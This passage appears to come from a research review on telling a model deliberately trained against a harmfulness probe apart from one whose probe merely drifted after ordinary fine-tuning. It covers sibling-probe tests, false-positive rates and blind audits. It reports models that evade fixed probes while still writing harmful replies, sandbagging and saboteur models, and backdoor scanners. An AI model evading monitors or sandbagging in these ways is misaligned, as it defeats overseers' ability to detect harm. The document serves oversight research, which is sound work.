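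*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) traced the effect of supervised fine-tuning to particular tokens in the prompt. Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and whether certain statements were true. Two of the models asked about authorship had a published version from every training stage, and in both the answers changed during supervised fine-tuning. Laubrock then swapped activations between versions. From the middle layers onwards, swapping activations at the tokens after the text, where the question appears and the answer begins, transferred the change. Swapping activations at the text itself did not, though these activations contributed in the earlier layers of one model.

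If harmfulness works the same way, post-training should affect a probe that averages over the user's message less than one that reads the last token before the answer. That would fit the different results Shire and Kim got from their two ways of reading the prompt, but Laubrock didn't test harmfulness, so the connection is speculative.

### Why later stages may disturb less

Preference training and reinforcement learning often include a penalty for departing from the starting model. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new model's next-token probabilities differ from the starting model's. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty, so it pushes the model towards the training examples however different they are from what the model would have written.

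Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four chat models on mathematics or programming, then measured 15 kinds of behaviour that the training wasn't meant to affect, such as refusing harmful requests and agreeing too readily with the user. Supervised fine-tuning changed these measures by an average of 4.96 percentage points. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check decides whether an answer is correct, changed them by 1.53 points.

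The KL penalty seems to explain some of the difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When Elcock and colleagues added a penalty to supervised fine-tuning for two of the models, the average change fell from 4.68 points to 2.29 at the strongest setting. Reinforcement learning still caused less change, so the penalty is probably not the only reason. Supervised fine-tuning also weakened the separation between desired and undesired behaviour in the activations, while reinforcement learning preserved it. However, the researchers didn't test a frozen harmfulness probe, and its scores could shift even when behaviour changes little.

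The smallest changes come from an early run in which Tsatsos applied his base-model probes to four successors trained by reinforcement learning alone. The cosine between a prompt's activation in the base model and in its successor averaged at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. He left these models out of his main study because they had barely changed, and he says they are not evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

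He also connects the result to the sparse weight changes that Mukherjee and colleagues found after reinforcement learning. Sparse changes make a small disturbance plausible but don't guarantee one. In a model with 7 billion weights, even 5% is 350 million. Duan's LoRA adapters also broke many probes while adding only a small number of weights. The number of changed weights doesn't show whether they move activations along a probe's direction.

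### When RLHF is a weak explanation for a failed probe

These results make RLHF a less convincing explanation for a large drop in a probe's detection. Suppose a frozen harmfulness probe's detection has halved between two versions of a model, and the developer says the only training between them was DPO and reinforcement learning. In the four later steps that Shire and Kim measured, detection changed by between −4.7 and +0.8 percentage points, so a halving would be far outside that range. A large change would be much less surprising if the developer also reported supervised fine-tuning, although the large changes in the published examples were usually increases.

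Four steps from two model families are a small sample, and they don't isolate RLHF in its original form, which uses a reward model trained on human comparisons. Two of the steps were DPO, and OLMo-2's last stage used verifiable rewards. Many of the chat models in the other comparisons had probably been through RLHF, but they had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

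Reinforcement learning can also substantially reduce a probe's accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed an OLMo-3 model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks, starting directly from the base model. During training, the accuracy of a frozen probe for the name-and-task pairings fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. Refitting the probe raised its accuracy to 79.2%, recovering about half of the loss, compared with nearly all of it in Duan's fine-tuned models. The model was also getting worse at the same task, so some of the information may have become harder to read. However, in another analysis of the same training, they found no clear trend in a refitted probe, and part of the data behind these results isn't public.

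The blog post *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) gives a second-hand account of a more extreme case, from a study called the Obfuscation Atlas. It reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on programming reduced the AUC of deception probes from 0.991 to 0.376, even though the training didn't penalize the model for triggering a detector. At an AUC of 0.376, the probes ranked honest text above deceptive text more often than not. If the account is accurate, even a probe's total failure after reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the probe was in the training signal.

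The property a probe detects may matter as much as the training stage. Tsatsos cites Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), who found that the way a model computes a refusal depends on the post-training method, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism. Preference training might therefore break a refusal probe but leave a harmfulness probe intact, so results for one can't set the expected range for the other.

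Preference training can also change behaviour while a probe's scores stay steady. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, found that OLMo 2 7B learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Shire and Kim's harmfulness probe registered almost no change across the DPO stage of OLMo 2 7B. Both results can hold because the probe measures whether the prompt is harmful and doesn't predict whether the model will comply. An examiner who saw worse behaviour alongside normal probe scores might suspect that someone had trained the model to misbehave without triggering the probe, but here ordinary preference data produced the same combination.

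An examiner needs the version saved after supervised fine-tuning to use any of these differences between stages. If the examiner has only the base model and the finished chat model, a large shift from supervised fine-tuning would hide a smaller one from later training, and the two could partly cancel out. In OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning raised detection by almost 19 points. If later training against a probe had lowered it by 15 points, the finished model would still have seemed slightly easier to monitor than the base model.

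## Which follow-up tests could tell training against a probe from ordinary drift?

The most promising test compares the probe that training may have targeted with other probes for the same concept. Ordinary updates don't depend on that particular probe, so its scores should change no more than the others' do. Refitting the probe, the most obvious follow-up, is nearly useless here because refitted probes usually work after either kind of change. The other checks can each rule out some explanations.

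The table lists the results an examiner should expect from each test, given access to both versions of the model and the suspected probe. The middle column assumes that the developer trained against one fixed probe and that the unwanted behaviour remained.

| Test | After training against a fixed probe | After a benign update |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the probe | AUC returns to about its old level | AUC usually returns to about its old level |
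| Use other probes for the same concept | The targeted probe's scores fall furthest | The suspected probe moves no more than the others, on average |
| Use probes for unrelated concepts | They change less than the targeted probe | They may change as much, or much less if the update concerned the probed concept |
| Check the direction of the score change | Scores fall for harmful and harmless text | Scores rise more often than they fall |
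| Compare behaviour with scores | Scores fall, behaviour stays | Either can change without the other |
| Ask what the activation difference is about | Perhaps the probed concept (untested) | The subject of the training data if it was narrow, little or nothing if it was broad |

Some of these predictions rest on experiments in which researchers openly trained models against probes. Others rest on reasoning alone.

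### What open training against probes left behind

The most detailed measurements come from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. For harmfulness, the researchers used two chat models that comply with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusal behaviour they had removed, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which had little refusal behaviour to begin with. In some of these runs they kept the probe fixed, and in others they kept refitting it to follow the model's changing activations. For honesty, they used the reasoning model Qwen3-14B.

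The fixed probe soon stopped flagging harmful replies, but the models kept writing them. On StrongREJECT, which scores how much a reply helps with a harmful request, every model trained against the fixed probe stayed above 0.40. Updating the probe during training substantially reduced harmfulness. Qwen's honesty score on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure, also rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

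The fixed probe failed because the activations shifted, but the updated probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from their original direction. That seems large compared with the 39 to 48 degrees Tsatsos found between probes fitted before and after distillation.

But Tsatsos didn't measure how far apart two probes on an unchanged model can be. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes on the same model, each on a different set of 500 samples. The average cosine between them was 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees. The researchers in Zurich and Tübingen refitted their probes on the same labelled examples each time, so different samples can't explain their 90 degrees. But an examiner who fits a new probe on different examples could easily get an angle of 76 degrees even if the model hasn't changed.

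### Why a successful refit doesn't help

The researchers trained models against probes, then fitted new linear probes from scratch. The table gives the AUC at each model's best layer. A "polytope" is a set of 16 non-linear probes that flags a reply if any one of them does. "Retrained" means the researchers replaced the probe with a newly fitted one at every step.

| Training signal | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
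|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One linear probe, fixed | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe, updated | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe, retrained | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Polytope, fixed | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Polytope, updated | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Polytope, retrained | 0.84 | 0.86 |

No refitted probe scored more than 0.04 below the starting model's probe. In Duan's tests, refitting after benign updates recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. If refitting usually works after both ordinary drift and training against a probe, a successful refit has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and can't distinguish between them.

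A failed refit isn't a reliable sign of training against a probe either. In Wehner and Fritz's preference-training experiment, held-out probes did worse on the model trained with an ordinary text classifier than on the one trained with a probe. The gap was wider for refitted probes, which scored 0.770 on the classifier-trained model and 0.926 on the probe-trained one.

Refitting also can't show whether the model still misbehaves. In the Zurich and Tübingen study, the new probes were applied to labelled replies from an existing dataset, so a high AUC shows only that the model's activations still distinguish harmful from harmless text, not that the model would write harmful text. Refitted honesty probes reached AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 even on models that had become considerably more honest.

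Results from the best layer can hide changes in other layers. When the researchers retrained the probe from scratch at every step, harmfulness became harder to detect in some later layers. An examiner could therefore compare retrained probes layer by layer, but would first need to know how often benign updates produce the same pattern.

### Did the suspected probe fall further than its siblings?

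Wehner and Fritz held some toxicity probes out of training to test whether a model had learned to lower one particular probe's score. The held-out probes used the same data source and layer as the targeted ones, but different samples. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on 10,000 toxic comments with and without a penalty based on probe scores. The table gives the AUC after fine-tuning.

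| Probes in the training signal | Targeted probes | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

When training included one probe, the targeted probe's AUC was 0.032 lower than in the control, while the held-out probes' AUC was 0.010 lower. This gap of 0.022 is in the direction the test predicts. When training included ten probes, the differences were 0.016 for the targeted probes and 0.014 for the held-out probes, a gap of 0.002.

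The gap didn't appear in preference training, where the probe only chose which of the model's replies to prefer. The probe ended with an AUC of 0.977, higher than the held-out probes' 0.938. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training rewards a model for keeping the distinction the probe uses to rank its replies. Their results come from one small model and one seed, so even the 0.022 gap could be noise.

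AUC is probably the wrong measure for this test. Wehner and Fritz believe their training lowered the scores but mostly preserved their order. The shift that defeated the fixed harmfulness probe had the same effect. The examiner should compare how far each probe's average score fell, measured in standard deviations of its original scores.

The geometry of the probes gives a rough prediction. Suppose training moves every activation a distance m against the targeted probe's direction. For another probe at an angle θ to it, with an equally wide spread of scores, the score falls by

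m cos θ

Wehner and Fritz measured an average cosine of 0.25. At that value, a fall of two standard deviations on the targeted probe would mean a fall of only half a standard deviation on a typical sibling probe. Real training changes weights in many layers, so it won't move activations in exactly one direction, and the gap between the two falls could be smaller. If the probes are nearly parallel, they will all fall together and the test can't work.

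The siblings have to match the suspected probe closely. They should read the same layer, because Bakker and Louizos found that benign updates can damage probes at some layers and not others. They should also come from the same data source. Suppose a developer builds a harmfulness probe from its own attack prompts, then uses the same prompts for ordinary safety training. That probe might move more than a sibling built from public prompts, even though its scores were never used in training. Building the siblings from random samples of the developer's own prompts would remove this difference.

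An examiner can't run this test without the original probe. A substitute fitted on the earlier checkpoint is only another sibling probe, so there is no original to compare it with.

### Did probes for other concepts move too?

If probes for several unrelated concepts fail together, the update probably disturbed the model broadly. For example, Tsatsos's control directions turned about as far as the safety direction. Training against a harmfulness probe should affect that probe more than a probe for, say, personal information. But ordinary training can also degrade the probes for one concept without affecting the rest.

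Duan's repair experiment covered four monitors and three fine-tuning updates, with 54 combinations of model, update, layer and probe for each monitor. The personal-information probes needed repair in 51 combinations, the harmfulness probes in 27, the high-stakes probes in 24 and the refusal probes in nine. The damage to the harmfulness probes came mainly from safety training; after privacy training, their typical AUC fell by only 0.017. The personal-information probes lost between 0.13 and 0.15 AUC after each of the three updates.

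A probe for one concept can fail on its own for benign reasons, either because the developer trained the model on that concept or because the probe is fragile. If a harmfulness probe collapses while the others keep working, the examiner has some reason to reject a broad disturbance as the cause, but no reason to think training against the probe is more likely than safety fine-tuning. The result is more suspicious if the developer says the update taught the model only mathematics, though the developer may have forgotten to mention safety data.

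### Which way did the scores go?

Training against a fixed harmfulness probe lowered the scores of both harmful and harmless replies. Benign updates more often raise scores, as did all six safety fine-tunes that Shire and Kim ran. A rise is therefore good evidence against this kind of training, at least for that probe, but the examiner still has to explain a fall.

The sharp fall after Mistral's v0.2 chat release shows that benign updates can lower scores too. Compression may also lower them. Shire and Kim cite a 2026 study in which a frozen harmfulness probe flagged fewer prompts after 2:4 pruning, which sets two of every four weights to zero to reduce the compute a model needs. In that study, the researchers recovered most of the lost detection by re-centring the activations on the compressed model's own average, without changing the probe's weights. Pruning a model before release could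 therefore lower scores much as training against a probe does.

It helps to compare how the probe's scores change on harmful and harmless replies. If only the harmful replies score lower, those replies may have become less harmful. That explanation is weaker if the harmless replies' scores drop by a similar amount.

### Has the unwanted behaviour gone?

A probe's score can fall because the model no longer does what the probe was built to detect. This is most easily mistaken for training against the probe when the probe is run on the model's own replies, since an update changes both the replies and the activations. An examiner who has both versions of the model can separate these effects by running each version's replies through both versions. The next table gives hypothetical average scores from one frozen probe on replies to harmful requests, with the threshold at zero.

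| Replies written by | Activations taken from | If the activations moved | If the replies improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | Earlier model | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Earlier model | Later model | −1.0 | 1.9 |
| Later model | Earlier model | 1.9 | −1.0 |
| Later model | Later model | −1.1 | −1.1 |

An examiner who scored only each model's own replies would see a fall from 2.0 to −1.1 in both cases. The cases differ in the middle two rows. On the left, the new replies score as harmful as the old ones on the earlier model's activations, so the fall comes from a change in the activations. That rules out better behaviour as the main cause, but the change could still be ordinary drift. The examiner should also judge the replies directly, because the old probe might score text in a new style incorrectly.

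Developers can use the third row of the table for training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to teach Gemma-3-12B-IT to withdraw or correct false claims in its own answers. During training, their reward probes read the text through a copy of the original model, so the model in training could not improve its reward by altering its activations unless the text changed too. The researchers report that the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate when it was used with their monitoring probes and chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Ten of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place.

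Prasad and colleagues rewarded good corrections for scoring high, but a developer could equally reward text for scoring low on harmfulness, using a probe that reads a copy of the original model. The probe would then affect training mainly by determining which text was rewarded, as an ordinary text classifier would, so an examiner would have little reason to expect an unusual shift in the later model's activations.

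How a model avoids harm might also seem to reveal its training. The harmfulness models that the Zurich and Tübingen researchers trained with updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and often wrote disrupted text or changed the subject instead. One answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". The models also stayed safe after the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal. Their StrongREJECT scores changed by between −0.03 and +0.07, while an ordinary Llama 3 8B chat model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.76.

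A lack of refusals and disrupted text are weak signs of training against a probe. The starting models rarely or never refused, and the training never showed them how to, so the probes may have little to do with the lack of refusals. The researchers note that circuit breakers, a safety method that redirects harmful activations, disrupt text in a similar way. Their honesty training also used probes but left Qwen's replies coherent and relevant.

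### What is the activation difference about?

An examiner can also compare the two models on text that has nothing to do with the suspected concept. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary text through models before and after fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtracted the earlier activation from the later one and averaged the result at each of the first five tokens:

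average difference = mean of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

They then used two methods to interpret this difference. One inserts it into a model's activations and records which words the model predicts. The other adds it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers an unrelated request. In a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the first method produced words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". With the second, the model promoted high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

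The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been about. They tested it on 33 models that they or others had trained on subjects such as false facts about baking or bad medical advice. The agent could ask each pair of models five questions, and it identified at least the broad subject in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. The traces stayed readable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with its original base model, so later narrow training can be detected even when the comparison also includes the changes from ordinary chat training.

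Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can do better on them by always favoring baking slightly. To test this, they took the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations, and replaced the fine-tuned activation's component in that direction with the base model's. The fine-tuned models then predicted their training text worse, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better.

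Broad training leaves far fewer detectable traces than narrow training, and chat training produced few or none. When the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the narrow data, the traces shrank considerably even when the added text was only a tenth the size of the narrow data. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the core topic. Mixing mostly removed the traces, though some relevant words remained in Qwen3 1.7B. It also made the models learn the false facts less thoroughly, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

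Nobody had trained any of the 33 models against a probe, so the study doesn't show whether such training leaves a readable trace. It might leave little, because each step of the harmfulness training in Zurich and Tübingen mixed 16 harmful or harmless prompts with 16 ordinary exchanges intended to keep the model close to its starting point. Fine-tuning traces mostly disappeared in a similar equal mixture, though the ordinary text there served a different purpose.

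Even a clear trace would show only the subject of the training. Words about weapons and crime could come from training against a harmfulness probe or from training on standard refusal examples. The test is more useful for checking a developer's account of an update. If the developer reports fine-tuning on customer-service transcripts and the difference is about explosives, the account is incomplete.

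### Which combination would be most specific?

The strongest case would combine four findings on the same set of texts:

- The suspected probe's scores fell for both harmful and harmless text.
- They fell clearly further than the scores of sibling probes from the same data and layer.
- Probes for unrelated concepts moved much less.
- The later model still wrote harmful replies, and the old probe still flagged them when it read them through the earlier model.

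Most safety fine-tuning would fail the first condition, and broad disturbances would usually fail the third. The fourth rules out a real improvement in behaviour. The sibling comparison is needed to rule out most of the remaining innocent explanations, because a benign update can meet the other three conditions by moving activations on the probed concept in an unlucky direction.

Mistral's v0.2 release looked like evasion of a probe that Shire and Kim had fitted themselves. The scores of other probes built from the same data in the same way should have fallen by a similar amount, on average. Comparing their probe with enough of these others, chosen at random, should therefore have cleared Mistral of training against it.

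This combination of tests has not been validated as a detector. The experiments above support separate parts of the argument for it on different models, and the sibling comparison rests on one small AUC gap from a single run. The experiments don't show how often all four findings occur together, either after benign updates or after training against a probe.

The combination would also miss many cases. Training against ten probes almost eliminated the gap between targeted and held-out probes in Wehner and Fritz's experiment, and preference training reversed it. Training with updated probes improved the behaviour, so those models would not meet the fourth condition. A developer who used a probe only to choose between finished models might leave no unusual shift, because each candidate could have come from an ordinary update.

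## Can the examiner's false-positive rate be known?

No examiner can yet give a reliable false-positive rate for a test of anti-probe training. Measuring the rate means running the test on models that had only ordinary training and counting the alarms. Nobody seems to have tried a published detector of anti-probe training on benign updates. An examiner could still get a valid rate by repeating the developer's training many times, or by using a random choice that had nothing to do with the training.

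### Which models count as a fair comparison?

The false-positive rate depends on which benign updates the examiner counts. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on 20,000 examples, and the examiner's test flags the result. The closest comparison would be models trained from the same checkpoint with the same data and settings, but with different random seeds and no probe in the training. If the test would flag 3 in 100 of these, its false-positive rate for this pipeline is 3%. The rate for public fine-tunes in general might be 1% or 30%, but neither figure would be much use here if this developer used far more safety data than most.

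The examiner also has to decide what, if anything, replaces the probe when training the comparison models. One option is to remove the probe's reward and change nothing else. Another is to replace the probe with an ordinary text classifier, because a developer who wanted less toxic replies and had no probe would probably have used something else. The choice matters because in Wehner and Fritz's preference training, the classifier-trained model would have looked the more suspicious of the two.

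### The missing counterfactual

Authors and publishers who accuse AI companies of training on their work face the same difficulty. Many proposed proofs rely on membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular text, usually by checking whether it predicts that text unexpectedly well. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that these tests can't give convincing evidence against a commercial model, because nobody can put a limit on their false-positive rate.

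A prediction is unusual only in comparison with the predictions of models that never trained on the text. To learn how often the test would wrongly flag such models, the accuser would have to train many of them on everything else in the original training set. But the accuser doesn't know what else was in that set, often doesn't know the training procedure, and couldn't afford to repeat the training.

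Researchers have tried to get round this by running the test on texts that the model can't have seen, such as articles published after its training. Zhang and colleagues object that this varies the text but keeps the same model, whereas the false-positive rate depends on what happens when the training varies. Suppose half of all training runs without a certain article would still, by chance, produce a model that predicts it well. If good prediction of that article counts as proof of training, the test's false-positive rate is 50%. But if the model predicts every other unseen article badly, an accuser who checks thousands of them will calculate a rate of zero. Newer articles also mention newer events, which makes them harder to predict whether or not the model trained on the disputed one.

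Most of this carries over to probes. An examiner who scores an updated model on 10,000 prompts learns exactly how far its scores have fallen, but not how often ordinary training would make them fall as far. Mistral's v0.2 chat release scored much lower on a probe that Mistral can't have trained against, so it corresponds to the unlucky run that happens to predict the article. Testing it on more prompts would only have confirmed the fall. The examiner can't simply use a rate from a laboratory study either, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an experiment with known training data establishes a low rate only for the models and data in that experiment.

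Their claim of impossibility applies less well here. Their accuser would have to repeat the training of a large model, but a LoRA fine-tune may take little enough compute to repeat many times, and a cooperative developer has the data and code to do so. An examiner who holds only the weights cannot repeat the fine-tune, so the argument applies to that examiner almost unchanged.

An examiner who relies on the developer's description of the training has a harder task, because a developer who wanted to hide a probe would leave it out. If reruns of the described pipeline look nothing like the suspect model, the examiner can conclude that the description is wrong or incomplete, but can't tell whether the developer hid a probe or just forgot to list a dataset.

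### Thousands of readings from a few models

Probe studies produce thousands of measurements, which can hide how few models they cover. The nearest published case to a test of anti-probe training is *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), which studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability. The first probes flagged 99% of the examples from benign fine-tunes. New probes, trained with a matched benign fine-tune as the comparison, flagged at most 1.5% within a single training run, but met a standard set in advance on only one of five held-out runs. More examples from the original run would not have exposed this failure on other runs.

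The usual correction is to calculate an effective sample size. If a study has n readings, with m from each model, and two readings from the same model have a correlation of ρ, then the readings are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Duan's 1,680 fine-tuning cells came from eight adapters, or 210 cells per adapter. The correlations in this table are illustrative.

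| Correlation within an adapter | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,680 |
| 0.1 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 |

Even a weak correlation removes most of the apparent evidence. Some correlations must have been strong, because a separate adapter and its merged copy nearly always failed on the same probes. Neighbouring layers also tend to agree, since each passes its activations to the next. Probes fitted with different seeds on overlapping prompts tend to agree too. Two checkpoints saved late in one training run share almost all of their training, so the second adds little evidence.

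Shire and Kim used five probe seeds and 1,000 random splits in each of their 18 main comparisons, which measures each update more precisely but doesn't add any updates. The false-positive rate fell to less than half in only one comparison, Mistral's v0.2 release. If the 18 were independent samples of benign updates, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval for the share with such a drop would run from about 0.1% to 27%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the comparisons come from only 16 updates, some of which are successive stages of the same model.

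A test that raises no false alarms can still have a high rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent clean models all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a scanner for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a planted phrase sets off. In its main task, the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Dividing 3 by 13 gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 23% for its false-positive rate, and the exact formula gives 21%. To show that the rate was below 1%, the researchers would have needed about 300 independent clean models with no false alarms.

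Repeating a test on the same model is no substitute for testing more models. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports on a detector for poisoned models, meaning models that someone has trained on planted examples so that they misbehave on certain tasks. The detector was run on 30 clean models, three times each with different random seeds, and flagged the same one model every time. Treating this as 3 false alarms in 90 independent runs gives a 95% interval of 0.7% to 9.4% for the false-positive rate. The correct count is one model in 30, which gives an interval of 0.1% to 17%.

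Dependence also affects any case that rests on several findings. Suppose a benign update has a 20% chance of producing each of four suspicious findings. If the findings were independent, all four would occur together in 0.16% of benign updates. If one kind of drift tends to cause them all, the figure could be as high as 20%. An examiner therefore has to measure how often the whole combination occurs instead of multiplying the separate rates.

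### How extra tests create false alarms

Suppose an examiner takes 24 independent readings from a benign model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one goes off is

1 − 0.95^24 = 0.71

or 71%. If all 24 readings always agreed, the chance would be only 5%. Readings from different layers of one model usually fall somewhere in between, but without benign models to measure, the examiner can't tell where.

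The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of readings. With 24 readings and an overall limit of 5%, each reading may raise an alarm in at most 0.21% of benign cases. The 5% limit then holds however the readings depend on one another, but the test becomes less sensitive.

*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) tries this in simulated audits with several rounds. With an honest but noisy party, each round gave a false alarm 4.4% to 5.4% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The Bonferroni correction kept the chance of any false alarm across the rounds at 6.5% or less, though it made the audits slower to catch a party that reported selectively. The researchers could check these figures because they could simulate as many honest parties as they liked. An examiner of language models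 has to know that a single reading really has a 5% error rate before dividing that rate by 24.

The count must also include tests the examiner tried but didn't report. An examiner who looks at the AUC, then the detection rate, then one topic at a time has had many chances to find something odd. One solution is to treat the worst of the 24 readings as the test's only result and compare it with the worst of the 24 on each benign model. This also accounts for the dependence between readings, because the benign models' readings are correlated in the same way.

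### Blind audits with harmless decoys

Some research teams have measured false accusations directly by mixing harmless models with harmful ones and asking an auditor to tell them apart. None of these audits concerned anti-probe training, but they show what can happen when an auditor judges whole models.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute audit in which one team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models, using transcripts, prompts and probes for deception. It wrongly classified all three benign models as sandbagging and missed one of the two that were. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, it still misclassified two of the three benign ones.

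The first team had given two of the benign models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to mislead the auditors. The third was an ordinary small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it seemed to perform badly for its size. The second team gave this model a 95% chance of sandbagging and never revised that figure, partly because the team ran out of time.

These decoys were meant to be difficult, so we can't infer the rate for ordinary models from three false accusations out of three. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate error rates from ten models, including five in a practice game, and a single team of auditors. They had also barred the first team from training its models against detectors that read a model's internals.

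Anthropic had more success with an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work without teaching them to hide it. A human auditor working with an automated one identified all three within two hours and accused neither of two benign models. But even a test that wrongly flagged three-quarters of benign models would have a 6% chance of flagging neither. One of the two was also a further fine-tune of the other, so they were hardly independent.

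The choice of benign models greatly affected how hard the audit was. Both benign models behaved more erratically than the Claude model that customers used at the time, and two of the three saboteurs received similar average scores to theirs from the automated auditor. Treutlein and colleagues say that if the benign models had behaved as well as the commercial one, those scores alone would have exposed every saboteur. An auditor who set the threshold just above the commercial model's scores would therefore have flagged all three saboteurs, but also both benign models. Similarly, a polished public release may be a poor stand-in for a developer's rough internal fine-tune when an examiner sets the threshold for a probe test.

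False alarms can also depend on how the auditor questions the model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an AI auditor that read a model's answers and tried to identify a hidden quirk without knowing what to look for. One of the models was a version of Llama that nobody had trained to have a quirk. Under one prompt, the auditor correctly concluded that there was none in only 8% of draws of 50 answers, and usually claimed that the model had a hidden goal of maximizing user engagement. Under two other prompts, it was right in 49% and 53% of draws. All three figures come from the same model, so they don't show how much the rate would vary between models.

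### Repeating the training

A developer who wants to answer a suspicion can let the examiner rerun the declared pipeline. The examiner chooses one measurement in advance, such as how far a probe's average score falls, and takes it on the suspect model and on m reruns with new random seeds. If b reruns show a fall at least as large as the suspect's, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (m + 1)

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the declared pipeline produced the suspect model. With 19 reruns, the smallest possible value is 1/20, or 5%. Reaching 1% takes 99 reruns, which may be practical for a small adapter but not for the full post-training of a large model.

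For this to work, the reruns have to include everything the developer did. If the developer trained five versions and released the one with the best benchmark score, each rerun must also train five and pick the best by the same benchmark. If a probe helped choose the training examples, every rerun on those examples also repeats the influence the examiner is looking for, and the suspect model will look ordinary.

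An examiner who can't get the original data can instead train a matched benign update, with the same starting model, method and amount of training. *SilentCall* (2026) proposes a screen of this kind for agents trained to make hidden tool calls. It measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a model's weights and its base model's weights. In Qwen3-4B, the gap was 0.0030 for a benign fine-tune and 0.0067 for a poisoned one. The poisoned model had trained for longer, so the researchers also compared the two at almost the same number of steps. But a single benign fine-tune can't show how much the gap varies between benign runs. If other benign runs ranged from 0.002 to 0.008, the gap would not distinguish the poisoned model from them.

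Fixing the criteria in advance makes either kind of comparison more trustworthy. Shire and Kim kept a registry of 137 entries, 107 of which stated a prediction, and published both failures and successes. For the second half of their main comparisons, they also registered, before any of the scores existed, the rule for choosing which model updates to test. An examiner likewise needs to fix the rule for choosing benign models in advance, because someone who has seen the suspect's results can pick models that make it look as unusual as they like.

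### Using a random choice made beforehand

Zhang and colleagues' own solution needs no comparison models. A news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article before publishing it. If the publisher later suspects that a company trained a model on the article, it can rank all the possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the model trained on neither the article nor anything its number influenced, the real number is equally likely to hold any rank, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top 1%. The publisher knows this rate without knowing anything about the company's training, because the publisher chose the number at random.

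Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that ordinary training often already contains a suitable random choice, because developers usually shuffle their training data. They wanted to help a developer, Alice, show that Bob built his model from hers. Models remember examples from late in their training slightly better than earlier ones, so if Bob started from Alice's model, his model should tend to give higher probabilities to the examples that she happened to use last.

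Alice calculates the rank correlation between those probabilities and the order in which she used the examples. To find how large a correlation could arise by chance, she can shuffle the order many times and recalculate the correlation each time. If Bob's model has nothing to do with her training, her real order is just another random shuffle. The chance that it gives the highest correlation among, say, 1,000 orders (hers and 999 shuffled ones) is then exactly 1 in 1,000. For this statistic, Kuditipudi and colleagues could use a known formula instead of shuffling, which let them calculate much smaller p-values. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the Pythia and OLMo models and got p-values of around 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases.

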